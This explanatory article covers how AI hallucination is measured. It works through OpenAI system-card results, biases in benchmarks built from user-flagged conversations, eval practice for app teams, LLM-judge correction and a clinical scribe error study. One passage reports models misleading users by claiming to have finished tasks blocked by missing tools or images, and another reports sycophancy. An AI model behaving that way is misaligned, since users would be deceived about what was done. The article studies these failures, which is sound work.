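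ChatGPT users also didn't always get gpt-5-thinking. A program called a router sent each question to either gpt-5-thinking or gpt-5-main, depending on the question's difficulty and what the user had asked for. If four questions in five had gone to gpt-5-main, about 10% of responses would have contained a major error, twice the rate for gpt-5-thinking.

### A grader that disagreed with people

OpenAI checked the grader by having people judge the claims it had extracted. Their judgments matched the grader's on 75% of the claims. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to correctly identify more errors than the people did, which made OpenAI more confident in the results.

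That explanation doesn't quite fit the numbers. If people had checked an ordinary sample of claims, and every disagreement was an error that only the grader had noticed, they would have disagreed with the grader on no more than the share of claims it marked wrong, which was about 13% for the worst model. They disagreed on 25%. Either the sample contained an unusual number of doubtful claims, or people also marked some claims wrong that the grader had accepted. Random grading mistakes would affect old and new models alike and would tend to shrink the measured gap between them, so they probably don't explain the improvement, though they do make the exact rates doubtful.

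OpenAI ran a second test on public questions, using FActScore's requests for biographies and LongFact's requests for detailed answers about particular things or broad concepts. o3 graded each answer by checking its claims one by one on the web. gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as o3 both with and without web access, so better searching can't be the whole explanation.

On SimpleQA, without web access, the difference was much smaller. The share of wrong answers fell from 46% for o3 to 40% for gpt-5-thinking, and the share of right answers rose from 54% to 55%. One possible reason is that a model writing a biography can leave out an uncertain date, whereas a SimpleQA question may ask for exactly that date. If so, much of GPT-5's improvement came from choosing better what to include, which helps readers who want an overview but not those who need the missing date.

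### What OpenAI rewarded

OpenAI says that it aimed to reduce factual errors when training GPT-5, among other goals, but it doesn't explain in the GPT-5 system card how the test results influenced the training. It is more specific there about two other problems.

One is a model's habit of pretending to have done something it couldn't do. OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking tasks with the search tool switched off, an image missing or some other obstacle, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't finish. It then measured how often the model's responses misled the user:

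| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Coding task with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Broken browsing tool | 61% | 11% |
| Missing image | 87% | 9% |

The improvement was much smaller on AbstentionBench, an academic test of unanswerable and badly posed questions. When the right response was to abstain, gpt-5-thinking abstained 53% of the time, compared with 44% for o3. The reward seems to have worked best in situations like those in training, though the two models also differ in other ways.

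The second problem is sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. OpenAI scored responses to production-like conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, gpt-5-main's sycophancy score was 64% lower than GPT-4o's. In live traffic, OpenAI found that sycophancy was 69% less common with gpt-5-main than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The fixed test therefore predicted the effect on real users fairly well. The card's section on hallucination has no comparable measurement from live traffic.

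### New figures for an old model

The AI news site Aigazine reports the results OpenAI published with GPT-5.2. The results include new figures for gpt-5-thinking, which OpenAI by then called GPT-5 Thinking.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking, at launch | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 Thinking, in the GPT-5.2 report | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
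| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

GPT-5 Thinking's rate of wrong claims had fallen to about a quarter of what it was at launch, while the share of its responses with a major error had risen by about half. A change in the prompts or the grading is the more likely explanation, because although OpenAI updates released models, an update is unlikely to have had both effects. At the launch rate of about 7.5 claims per response, a 1.1% error rate would mean only about 8 wrong claims per hundred responses. For 7.3% of responses to contain a major error, almost every wrong claim would have to be major and in a separate response. The figures would be easier to explain if the answers were longer or the grader split them into more claims. A chart that ran from 4.5% at GPT-5's launch to 0.8% for GPT-5.2 would therefore greatly exaggerate the progress.

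In the later test, GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on both measures. OpenAI had committed that spring to treating hallucination as a possible reason to block a launch. If it saw a similar rise in hallucination before releasing GPT-5.1, it evidently didn't consider the rise large enough to block the launch.

### Conversations that users flagged

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a later test made from ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors, with identifying details removed. OpenAI measures how often a model's response contains any error and how often it repeats the error the user flagged.

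Testing on hard prompts lets a team detect a change between two models sooner and for less money, because it has to grade fewer responses. If 5% of ordinary responses contain a major error, the team has to grade 1,000 of them to find 50. If half the responses to a set of hard prompts contain errors, grading 100 is enough.

A test made from conversations that users flagged can't be used to measure how often ChatGPT is wrong, as OpenAI itself warns. Users flag a conversation because they think something has gone wrong in it, so the test contains a far higher share of difficult questions than ordinary traffic does. It also contains only errors that somebody noticed, so it will include few of the errors that users find most convincing. A lawyer may recognise a made-up statute, but a plausible false date in the history of a small town may fool everyone who reads it. Some flags will also be mistaken,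 because users are sometimes wrong.

### The older model's disadvantage

A test made from an older model's failures can also make a newer model look better when it isn't. Suppose two models each have a 10% chance of answering any question wrongly on each attempt. The old model gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and those 100 become the test. The new model will get only about 10 of them wrong, which looks like a 90% improvement, but the old model would also get about 10 wrong if it tried again. This is called regression to the mean, and it happens because results selected for being unusually bad are partly due to bad luck, which usually doesn't repeat.

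Running the old model again removes that effect, and OpenAI seems to do this, because it reports new error rates for older models. But models also have lasting weaknesses. Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions, the old model always fails the same 100, and the new model also always fails 100, 20 of which are the same as the old model's. On a test made from the old model's failures, the old model gets every question wrong and the new model gets 20% wrong, even though they are equally accurate over the full 1,000. A test made from the new model's failures would produce the opposite result.

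A fairer comparison would use failures from both models, failures from a third model, or a random sample of conversations. OpenAI recognises the problem in another part of the Astra card, which tests whether hostile prompts can make models give dangerous help. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, did worse than Astra on that test, and OpenAI says this is expected because the prompts were designed to defeat earlier models. OpenAI does not include a similar caveat in the hallucination section, where it compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol.

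The size of the bias depends on which models made the errors in the set. The comparison favours Astra if most of the flags came from users of GPT-5.6 Sol, and is more even if they came from much older models. The measure of repeated errors favours newer models in either case, because it doesn't count a different error made in place of the flagged one. Only the broader measure, which covers any error, would count it.

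Neither measure would show that a model had begun to write less. If each claim has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, a response with eight claims has a 34% chance of containing an error, and a response with four has a 19% chance. Halving the length would therefore cut the response-level rate by almost half without making any claim more reliable. OpenAI guarded against this in the chart for GPT-5 by including the number of correct claims. On HealthBench Professional, a test of answers for clinicians on which longer answers tend to score higher, OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. The description of the user-flagged test mentions no adjustment for length.

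### GPT-5.5 Instant to GPT-6.1 Terra

In May 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 Instant as ChatGPT's new default model and compared it with GPT-5.3 Instant. In *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*, Peters reports that the new model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims on high-stakes prompts about medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on difficult conversations that users had flagged. These are relative reductions, so they don't give the absolute error rates that a hospital, for example, would need. A fall of 52.5% could be from 20% to 9.5% or from 2% to 0.95%.

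If selection had produced most of the improvement, the flagged conversations should have shown the larger fall. They showed the smaller one, which is mildly reassuring, although the two sets probably differ in difficulty as well as subject.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on the flagged conversations and repeated the flagged error significantly less often. The difference was greatest when the models were set to answer quickly with little reasoning. OpenAI also used a test with the same name for two smaller models in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and for another in *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

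That last model was GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model for high-volume work, released in October. Its hallucination rate was 16.7% at low reasoning effort, compared with 53.6% for its predecessor, and 4.3% at maximum effort. Rates above 50% are plausible for a collection of hard cases but would be alarming for ordinary conversations.

Moving from the old model to the new one cut the rate by a factor of 3.2, and raising the new model's effort from low to maximum cut it by a factor of 3.9, so the effort setting mattered at least as much as the new release. A developer who chooses Terra because it is fast and cheap will probably run it at low effort, which makes the 16.7% rate at that setting more relevant to them than the 4.3% at maximum effort.

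OpenAI now replaces its models so often that it matters a great deal which flagged conversations it chooses. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* came out in November, less than three months after GPT-6 Astra. By the time OpenAI has turned complaints about a model into a test, that model may be two releases old.

### GPT-5.5 on an outside test

GPT-5.5 improved on OpenAI's internal test of prompts that had previously caused hallucinations, as GPT-5.4 had. On AA-Omniscience, which measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, GPT-5.5 had one of the worst rates among leading models. arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) listed GPT-5.5 at 86%, Claude Fable 5 at 48% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 36%.

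The Substack newsletter karozieminski points out that GPT-5.5 also had the highest accuracy that Artificial Analysis had recorded, at 57%. It therefore answered about 37% of all the questions incorrectly, which gave it a net score of about 20.

An OpenAI employee objected, among other defences, that AA-Omniscience doesn't allow web search, which OpenAI trains its models to use. This is a fair objection to treating the rate as a measure of ChatGPT, since search clearly reduced GPT-5.2's errors on HalluHard. But the other models also took AA-Omniscience without search, so the lack of search can't easily explain why GPT-5.5 did so much worse. OpenAI also noted in the GPT-5 card that many requests from developers' software don't use search, and gave this as a reason to reduce errors made from memory.

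Another defence was that the test gives no credit for hedging. If X is wrong, a model that replies "I think it's X, but I'm not sure" gets the same mark as one that states X flatly. This is a weakness in the scoring, because the hedge warns the reader that the answer may be wrong. But it could explain GPT-5.5's poor result only if GPT-5.5 hedged much more than its rivals, and the employee gave no evidence that it did. The test's prompt also invites models to say they don't know, so an unsure model can do that instead of giving a hedged answer.

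The employee added that models that ask clarifying questions score better on the test, even if they would hallucinate once those questions were answered. This could raise some rivals' scores, though a question about a single fact seldom needs clarifying. The employee also conceded that Anthropic had done well on this measure and hoped OpenAI would catch up.

Both results can be right. A model can improve on the internal test by knowing a fact that its predecessor got wrong or by declining to guess. AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate leaves out the questions the model got right, so it mostly measures whether the model declines to guess. A model that learned more facts but kept guessing about the rest would do better on OpenAI's test and still have a hallucination rate of 86%. GPT-5.5's record accuracy fits this explanation, but only OpenAI could confirm it, by separating the new right answers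 from the new abstentions.

arrowtsx.dev blames the size of the largest models for their failure to say "I don't know". The post's own figures make that doubtful, since it calls Fable 5 one of the biggest models in the world and gives it a rate little more than half of GPT-5.5's. Training and instructions probably matter more than size.

### Astra's figure goes down and comes back up

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch post of 3 September 2026, gives rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol on an "Internal hallucination benchmark". Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the page for *Fortune* and reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that those figures had briefly been different.

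| Archived copy or report | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Sol's rate ÷ Astra's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 September, 2:23 p.m. | 4.2% | 12.2% | 2.9 |
| 3 September, 5:20 p.m. | 2.0% | 9.4% | 4.7 |
| 4 September, evening | 4.2% | 12.2% | 2.9 |

Astra looked about three times as reliable as Sol in the first version and almost five times as reliable in the revision, although the gap in percentage points narrowed slightly, from 8.0 to 7.4. Both models' rates dropped by between two and three points, which suggests that a change in the test conditions or the grading affected them both.

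OpenAI told Forlini that scores on most evals vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, the surrounding software and the run, and that it had corrected the numbers to reflect its best estimate of the available models' performance. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, said that late changes are common because launch details are often still shifting. Two of Anthropic's scores on a health test went up, so not every change to the page favoured OpenAI.

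A difference of a few points would matter little to a score of 80%, but here it halved the reported rate. The number of questions determines whether chance could explain that. With 100 questions and a true rate of 4.2%, the standard error, which is the typical size of a chance deviation, is 2 points, so a result of 2% would not be unusual. With 2,000 questions, the standard error is less than half a point, and a result of 2% would be very unlikely. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the system card doesn't give the number of test items.

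It is unclear what the benchmark counts. OpenAI lists it among its alignment results, next to tests of whether Astra respects restrictions. It may count false claims that a model makes about its own capabilities. Elsewhere in the launch post, OpenAI says that Astra was three times less likely than Sol to make such claims in one test, and the ratio of 12.2% to 4.2% is also about three. However, Astra's 4.2% is almost identical to the 4.3% that Terra achieved at maximum effort, which would make sense if both figures came from a test of factual errors. Readers therefore can't tell whether the 4.2% is relevant to how well Astra gets facts such as dates right.

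Chen wants companies to explain what changed whenever they revise a score. OpenAI already does this in places. In the Astra system card's dated change log, OpenAI reports that it corrected the model's HealthBench scores on 22 September because of a misconfigured test.

### What outsiders cannot check

Other researchers can repeat much of the GPT-5 test that used LongFact and FActScore, because the questions are public and OpenAI published its grading prompts, but they can't repeat the tests built from ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI has good reasons to withhold those conversations, since people wrote them in private and later models could more easily train on them if they were published. It could still publish basic facts about the test, but the Astra card's section on hallucination omits the number of conversations, when OpenAI collected them, which models' errors they contain, whether the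 models could search the web, and how often the grader agreed with people.

Flagged conversations are also an obvious source of training data. If OpenAI trained Astra on some of them, or on close copies, Astra might repeat fewer errors only because it had learned the corrections. OpenAI says it built several of its alignment tests after Astra's training had finished, but it does not say this about the hallucination test.

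Outsiders also cannot tell how closely the figures match what a ChatGPT user sees. According to OpenAI, the scores in the launch post are the best that each model achieved at any effort setting, and the tests ran in a research environment or through the developer interface, where the instructions and tools may differ from ChatGPT's. A live comparison like the one OpenAI used for sycophancy would avoid much of this uncertainty. OpenAI could randomly assign users to the old or new model and grade a random sample of responses for factual errors. Nobody would then need to select failures, although outsiders would still have to trust OpenAI's grader.

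## Evals written by teams that build applications

Most companies that offer a chatbot pay a developer such as OpenAI for access to a model, or download an open one, rather than train their own. They can change only the prompt, the documents that retrieval supplies, and any checks on the replies. Their evals are usually small, with perhaps a hundred examples graded by one or two people. At that size, grading errors and chance can easily outweigh the improvement a team hopes to see.

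### From "be accurate" to pass or fail

Suppose a shop's support assistant sometimes misstates the refund policy. Customers have 30 days to return an item, but get store credit instead of money for opened electronics. The shop's only standard is "be accurate", which graders can interpret differently. If a customer asks about opened headphones and the assistant replies "You can return them within 30 days", one grader might pass the reply because it is true, while another might fail it because the customer will expect money.

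hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a guide by the engineer Hamel Husain and the researcher Shreya Shankar, recommends starting with real conversations. The shop would collect about 100 varied ones. Somebody who knows the policy well would read at least the first 30 without help from an AI model and write a note on anything that went wrong. That person would then sort the notes into types of failure and count them.

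For example, nine of the 100 conversations might contain a mistake about refunds. In five, the assistant wrongly promised refunds for opened electronics. In the other four, it told customers they had 60 days to get a refund because the search tool had fetched last year's policy. The first mistake calls for a clearer prompt, and the second calls for fixing the search tool. Counting "inaccurate" replies would not have shown that the two mistakes needed different fixes.

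The team can now write a criterion that two people would apply in much the same way:

- A reply fails if it gives a deadline, condition or form of refund that the current policy does not give for that item.
- A reply fails if it tells a customer to return opened electronics without mentioning store credit.
- If the policy answers the question, a reply that doesn't answer it fails.
- If the policy doesn't answer the question, a reply passes only if it says so and offers to transfer the customer to a member of staff.

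Husain and Shankar prefer pass/fail judgments to ratings from 1 to 5 because graders disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4 and often choose a middle rating when unsure.

The test set would include the nine failures, some ordinary refund questions, and some that the policy doesn't cover. The guide suggests using about equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions to test whether a model declines when it should, so that an assistant can't pass by transferring every customer to staff.

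The team then removes the old policy from the search index and reruns the test set. Next, it adds a line about opened electronics to the prompt and runs the test set again. If the results hold up, the team can release the new version gradually. *When "Better" Prompts Hurt* (Commey, 2026) recommends sending the new version 5–10% of traffic, watching it for 24 to 48 hours, and going back to the old version if pass rates drop.

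Husain and Shankar suggest that after release, teams read at least 100 new conversations in each review, typically every two to four weeks. They suggest choosing some of the conversations at random, because a customer wrongly told that the return deadline is 60 days has no reason to complain until the shop refuses the return.

### What happened when a prompt got "better"

A change that repairs one behaviour can damage another, so the team has to rerun the whole test set and not only the refund questions. Commey tested this on two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with 30 cases for each of three tasks:

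- extracting data in JSON, a format that other programs can read;
- answering questions from supplied sources, with citations;
- following instructions about format and about what to refuse.

Each case started with a short prompt written for its task. Commey then tried several additions of the kind prompt-writing advice recommends, including a list of generic rules, a full "improved" system prompt, and general guidance worded to avoid conflict with the task's own instructions. Each model answered each case once per prompt, and a case passed only if the answer met every automatic check. The table gives the number of cases passed out of 30.

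| Model and task | Task prompt only | With generic rules | With "improved" system prompt | With non-conflicting guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, data extraction | 0 | 2 | 28 | 29 |
| Llama, answers from sources | 19 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama, instructions | 20 | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| Qwen, data extraction | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| Qwen, answers from sources | 26 | 9 | 16 | 21 |
| Qwen, instructions | 20 | 17 | 19 | 23 |

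The "improved" prompt made both models much better at extracting data but worse at answering from sources. On the latter task, Llama passed only three fewer cases, which chance could explain, but Qwen passed ten fewer. With the generic rules, Qwen passed 17 fewer.

With the "improved" prompt, Llama's total rose from 39 to 68 out of 90 and Qwen's from 50 to 65, but both did worse on the task most closely related to hallucination. A team that looked only at the total would have released the prompt. Even that task measures hallucination only indirectly, because its checks tested for citation marks and expected words, not for whether the sources supported the answer. Commey says the checks don't establish faithfulness.

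The extraction results also show how much an eval's result can depend on its pass criterion. In the first version of the experiment, from January 2026, Llama passed all 20 extraction cases with the task prompt alone and 18 with the "improved" one, so the new prompt seemed to do harm. That version accepted JSON with other text around it. The revised version required the whole reply to be valid JSON, and Llama's score with the task prompt alone fell to zero out of 30. Commey also added cases, but the stricter rule is probably the main reason the prompt's apparent effect reversed. Either rule is reasonable, and the right choice depends on whether the program that receives the reply can ignore the extra text.

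### Criteria that shift during grading

The shop's criterion would probably change as people used it. Shankar and colleagues (2024) observed nine practitioners who had experience building on language models, and called this change "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* The participants used EvalGen, a tool in which a person marks outputs good or bad while GPT-4 writes candidate checks. EvalGen keeps the checks that agree best with the person's marks. Most participants judged a model's attempts to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets.

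Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. One participant said of deciding what the criterion should be, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Another gave some outputs a bad mark just to be consistent with earlier marks.

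This kind of drift is a serious problem for a team trying to measure hallucination, because if graders become more lenient, the measured error rate falls even though the assistant is no better. The shop could guard against this by keeping its old outputs and regrading them whenever the criterion changes. Shankar and colleagues suggest something similar, and compare it to teachers who revise a marking scheme partway through a pile of essays, then regrade the essays they have already marked.

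They also doubt that criteria ever fully settle, because new outputs keep raising questions, but sessions of about an hour are too short to establish that. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), an ethnographic study, followed experts who helped develop criteria for judging a chatbot. The experts made the criteria more descriptive in their first review, but made no major structural changes after using the chatbot. This is some evidence that the main points can settle while the wording is still improving.

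People can also grade the same work differently at different times without having changed their standards. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The ratings were only moderately consistent, at 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect. An individual's rating had to change by more than 4.4 points out of 10 for the team to be confident that the change was real.

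Between the two rounds, the team tuned an AI system to the first ratings and used it to choose new ideas. The apparent improvement disappeared once the team adjusted for the change in ratings of the unchanged idea. That change averaged only 0.44 points and was not statistically significant, so the study is better evidence of noisy grading than of a general change in standards. Research ideas are also much harder to grade than refund deadlines. A shop could check its graders with little extra work by mixing a few old replies into each new batch.

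### Whether to write the evals first

Some practitioners think a team should write its evals before it builds the product. Commey advises developers not to start coding until they know which qualities they want, and to write about 20 test examples immediately. The argument is that otherwise they will judge each change by impression and learn from customers when one has broken something. Anthropic's guide also warns of disagreements about the specification, which early tests would settle before anyone has built anything.

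Husain and Shankar generally advise against this approach, which they call eval-driven development. They recommend writing evals for errors that somebody has found. A language model can fail in so many ways that a team can't predict which failures will matter, and the team may spend weeks writing tests for ones that never happen. They also think a detailed rubric written in advance can narrow what graders notice. A grader checking whether an assistant followed the refund procedure may overlook how frustrating the procedure is for customers.

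They make an exception for constraints where the team knows exactly what success looks like, such as never mentioning a competitor. The shop's 30-day limit is one of these, so the shop could have written a test for it before the assistant existed. But it would have been hard to predict that the search tool would fetch last year's policy, or that the assistant would leave out store credit. The shop would do best to start with tests for its written rules and add the rest after reading conversations. Commey's process also allows for this, since it runs in a loop and feeds production failures back into the tests.

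The EvalGen sessions give some support to reading outputs before choosing criteria. The two participants who began by grading found it very useful, and one of them discovered rules that weren't in the prompt. Another participant regretted choosing criteria before looking at examples. However, most participants were working on an assigned task with no customers and no written policy, so they had little basis for criteria until they saw the outputs. A refund manager has much more to base criteria on. The comparison planned in *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems* would be more informative than either side's experience.

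### Checking a judge against people

A program that searches replies for "60 days" would miss "you've got a couple of months", so the shop would probably use an LLM judge. The judge could assess the whole reply or, as in the factuality-training experiments, each claim separately.

The team needs to know how many of the bad replies the judge flags and how many of the good ones it passes. Overall accuracy doesn't show this. If 6% of replies misstate the policy, a judge that passes every reply is 94% accurate but flags none of the bad ones.

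To measure both rates, Husain and Shankar recommend that an expert label 100 to 200 examples for each type of failure. The team can put 10–20% of these in the judge's prompt as illustrations. It uses about half of the rest to improve the judge and saves the other half for a final check, since a judge tuned repeatedly on the same examples may do worse on new ones. The final set should ideally have 30 to 50 failures and as many passes. Even with 40 failures, a judge that seems to catch 70% might really catch 55% or 80%.

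Recent judges differ widely in the kind of mistake they make. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, compared OpenAI's gpt-6-sol with five "decision models", which choose between fixed verdicts instead of writing text and cost far less to run. One test used 2,675 answers, summaries and other texts that language models had written from source documents. Human annotators had marked anything the documents contradicted or didn't support.

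Three of the judges had almost the same balanced accuracy, about 82.6%, which is the average of the catch rate and the clearance rate. The last two columns below show estimated results if each judge kept its error rates on a product where 6% of outputs contain a hallucination.

| Judge | Hallucinations missed | Sound outputs wrongly flagged | Outputs it would flag | Share of flags that are right |
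|---|---|---|---|---|
| pplx | 31.5% | 3.2% | 7% | 58% |
| jev | 20.6% | 14.4% | 18% | 26% |
| gpt-6-sol | 5.9% | 28.8% | 33% | 17% |

A team that reported the raw share of flagged outputs as its hallucination rate would get 7% or 33% for the same product, depending on which judge it used. If staff read every flagged reply before it goes out, gpt-6-sol is the better judge because it will let very few errors through, though five out of six of its flags will be false alarms. The pplx judge is better for blocking replies automatically, because it would block far fewer good ones.

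The judges' stated confidence helps only a little in finding their mistakes. Across the whole study, gpt-6-sol gave a confidence of at least 90% for 88% of its decisions, and those decisions included 69% of its mistakes. Performance also depended on the kind of error. jev missed about a fifth of the hallucinations in the source-document test but 81% of the contradictions in one set of step-by-step reasoning. A judge's published score on one kind of hallucination therefore doesn't reliably predict how well it will catch errors about refund policies.

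### Correcting the judge's figure

Suppose the shop's judge flags 8% of replies. Tests against human labels show that it catches 70% of true hallucinations and clears 96% of sound replies, so it wrongly flags 4% of the sound ones. If the true hallucination rate is *r*, the flags come from two sources:

0.08 = 0.70*r* + 0.04(1 − *r*)

Solving for *r* gives

*r* = (0.08 + 0.96 − 1)/(0.70 + 0.96 − 1) = 0.04/0.66 ≈ 6%

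The true rate is the flag rate plus the clearance rate minus one, all divided by the catch rate plus the clearance rate minus one. This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator from 1978, which epidemiologists use to correct for imperfect diagnostic tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way for LLM judges.

The uncorrected figure also understates progress. If the shop halved its true hallucination rate from 6% to 3%, the judge's flag rate would fall only from 8% to 6%. False alarms would keep it at 4% even if the assistant stopped making mistakes. Once the true rate is above about 12%, the uncorrected figure is too low, because missed hallucinations outnumber false alarms.

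The corrected figure can still be very uncertain. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for a confidence interval that accounts for sampling error in both the judged replies and the human-labelled examples. If the shop had judged 1,000 replies and measured the judge on 100 hallucinations and 100 sound replies, the 95% interval would run from zero to about 12%. It is this wide mainly because the clearance rate is uncertain. If that rate were 92% instead of 96%, false alarms would account for the entire 8% of replies that the judge flagged.

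Lee and colleagues recommend labelling more of the kind of example that contributes most to the uncertainty, which for the shop is sound replies. With 500 sound replies and the same 100 hallucinations, the interval narrows to between about 2% and 10%. Sound replies are also easier to find. At a true hallucination rate of 6%, a random sample would need more than 1,600 replies to include 100 hallucinations, so the team would have to search for hallucinations deliberately. The correction still works if the sample has a higher share of hallucinations than ordinary traffic, provided that the judge detects them equally well in both. It may not do so if the search finds mostly obvious hallucinations.

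Comparing two versions of a product is riskier, because a team might measure the judge on the old version's replies and use the same two rates to correct the figure for the new version. Suppose the new prompt makes the assistant's mistakes subtler, so that the judge catches only 40% of them, and the true hallucination rate rises from 6% to 8%. The judge would flag about 6.9% of the new replies, and the old correction would reduce that to 4.4%, so the team would report an improvement even though the assistant had become worse.

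*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a reversal of this kind in real data. It scores a judge by adding the catch and clearance rates and subtracting one, so a useless judge gets 0, a perfect one gets 1, and the shop's gets 0.66. On a set of biology questions, a judge built on Mistral Large scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. A comparison that used the same correction for both models ranked them in the wrong order with high confidence.

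The remedy is to have people label some replies from each version. Based on simulations, Fiedler favours a method called PPI++, which starts from the error rate in the human-labelled replies and uses the judge only to refine it. A poor judge then distorts the estimate less, though it also saves the team less labelling.

### No failures in 100 trials

If the repaired assistant answers 100 refund questions without a mistake, its true error rate could still be about 3%. An assistant that gets 3% of replies wrong has about a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of getting 100 in a row right. As a rule of thumb, if there are no failures in *n* trials, the error rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. To rule out a rate above 1%, the shop would need about 300 questions without a failure. Commey uses a slightly more cautious method, which gives an upper limit of 11.4% for zero failures in 30 trials.

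The rule assumes that the questions are independent and resemble what customers ask. Running one question 100 times shows how consistently the assistant answers that question, but very little about how it answers others. The rule also assumes perfect grading. If a judge catches only 70% of mistakes, an error rate of about 4% is still compatible with no flags in 100 replies.

Finding a difference between two versions takes many more examples. Suppose a change cuts the true error rate from 6% to 3%. If the shop tests each version on 100 typical questions, the new version has about a one in five chance of making at least as many mistakes as the old one. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the shop would need around 750 questions for each version. A test set of known hard cases, like OpenAI's flagged conversations, needs fewer.

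### Evidence from live products

There is little controlled evidence that this way of working reduces errors in products that people use. Commey ran the prompt experiment on a single desktop computer, with cases partly generated from templates, and says the experiment can't be used to estimate reliability in production. The EvalGen study ended before anyone deployed anything. Husain and Shankar say they have spent 60–80% of development time in their projects on error analysis and evaluation. This suggests they find the work worthwhile, but they give no error rates for similar projects that skipped it. They describe their advice as "sharp opinions about what works in most cases". A clinical study did track error rates through repeated changes to a prompt.

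Research on tools is also at an early stage. *TaskEval* (Widanapathiranage, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that generates evals for teams that have no test set. In tests, the program worked correctly for 28 of 30 charts and 27 of 30 questions about documents. Case studies in industry are still to come. The paper cites Kalai and colleagues' preprint to support the idea that better evals reduce hallucination, but that preprint did not study application teams.

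A direct test would have to randomize teams as well as customers. Researchers could give a dozen teams the same model, refund policy and budget, ask half of them to write evals, and have independent graders count the false statements each assistant makes to real customers. That would be expensive, and a company that already believes in evals would have little reason to pay for it.

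## Testing AI summaries of medical consultations

An AI scribe listens to a medical consultation and drafts the note for the patient's record. If the draft contains a false statement and the doctor signs it, other clinicians may rely on it for years. Tortus AI, a London company that sells an AI scribe, has published an unusually detailed account of how it measured such errors and changed its prompts in response. The paper, *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), reports 18 experiments in which doctors checked 450 notes sentence by sentence. All its authors worked for Tortus, whose brochure reprints the paper and advertises the method as part of every deployment.

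### What the doctors counted

Most of the experiments used 25 mock consultations from PriMock, a public dataset in which real clinicians talk to actors playing patients. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote a note from each transcript, and two doctors checked each note against its transcript. They marked a sentence in the note as a hallucination if nothing in the transcript supported it, and a sentence in the transcript as an omission if it was clinically relevant and missing from the note. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

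The team sorted hallucinations into four types (the examples here are invented):

- Fabrication (43%): the note records a blood test that nobody mentioned.
- Negation (30%): the note says "no chest pain" when the patient reported chest pain.
- Contextual (17%): the note attaches one drug's side effects to another drug.
- Causality (10%): the note blames a headache on stress when the doctor gave no cause.

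It sorted omissions by whether the missing information concerned the current problem, the patient's history, or the explanation and plan. It classed either kind of error as major if leaving the error uncorrected could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sentences | 191 of 12,999 in the notes (1.5%) | 1,712 of 49,590 in the transcripts (3.5%) |
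| Average per note | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| Major errors | 84 (44%) | 286 (17%) |

There were nine omissions for every hallucination. The two percentages suggest a ratio of only a little over two to one because hallucinations are measured as a share of the note and omissions as a share of the transcript, which is almost four times as long. Asgari and colleagues stress that a hallucination was more likely than an omission to be major, but omissions were so much more common that there were still more than three major omissions for every major hallucination.

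The 1.5% figure averages results from good prompts and bad ones that the team abandoned, and one of the 18 experiments tested notes written by clinicians. The figure is therefore not the error rate of any product.

For major errors, the team also scored risk from 1 to 5, based on how often an error occurred and how much harm it could do. In the grid in Asgari and colleagues' 2024 preprint, a trivial error that appears in over 90% of notes scores 3, the same as an error that appears in under 1% of notes but could kill several people. A test of 25 notes is far too small to show that an error appears in under 1% of notes.

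### Prompts that helped and one that hurt

After each round of labelling, the team changed the prompt or the workflow and tested again. The table gives totals over 25 notes.

| Change | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| More specific instructions (Experiment 3 to 8) | 4 → 1 | 24 → 10 | 114 → 74 |
| Extracting facts before writing (Experiment 3 to 5) | 4 → 25 | 24 → 47 | 114 → 188 |
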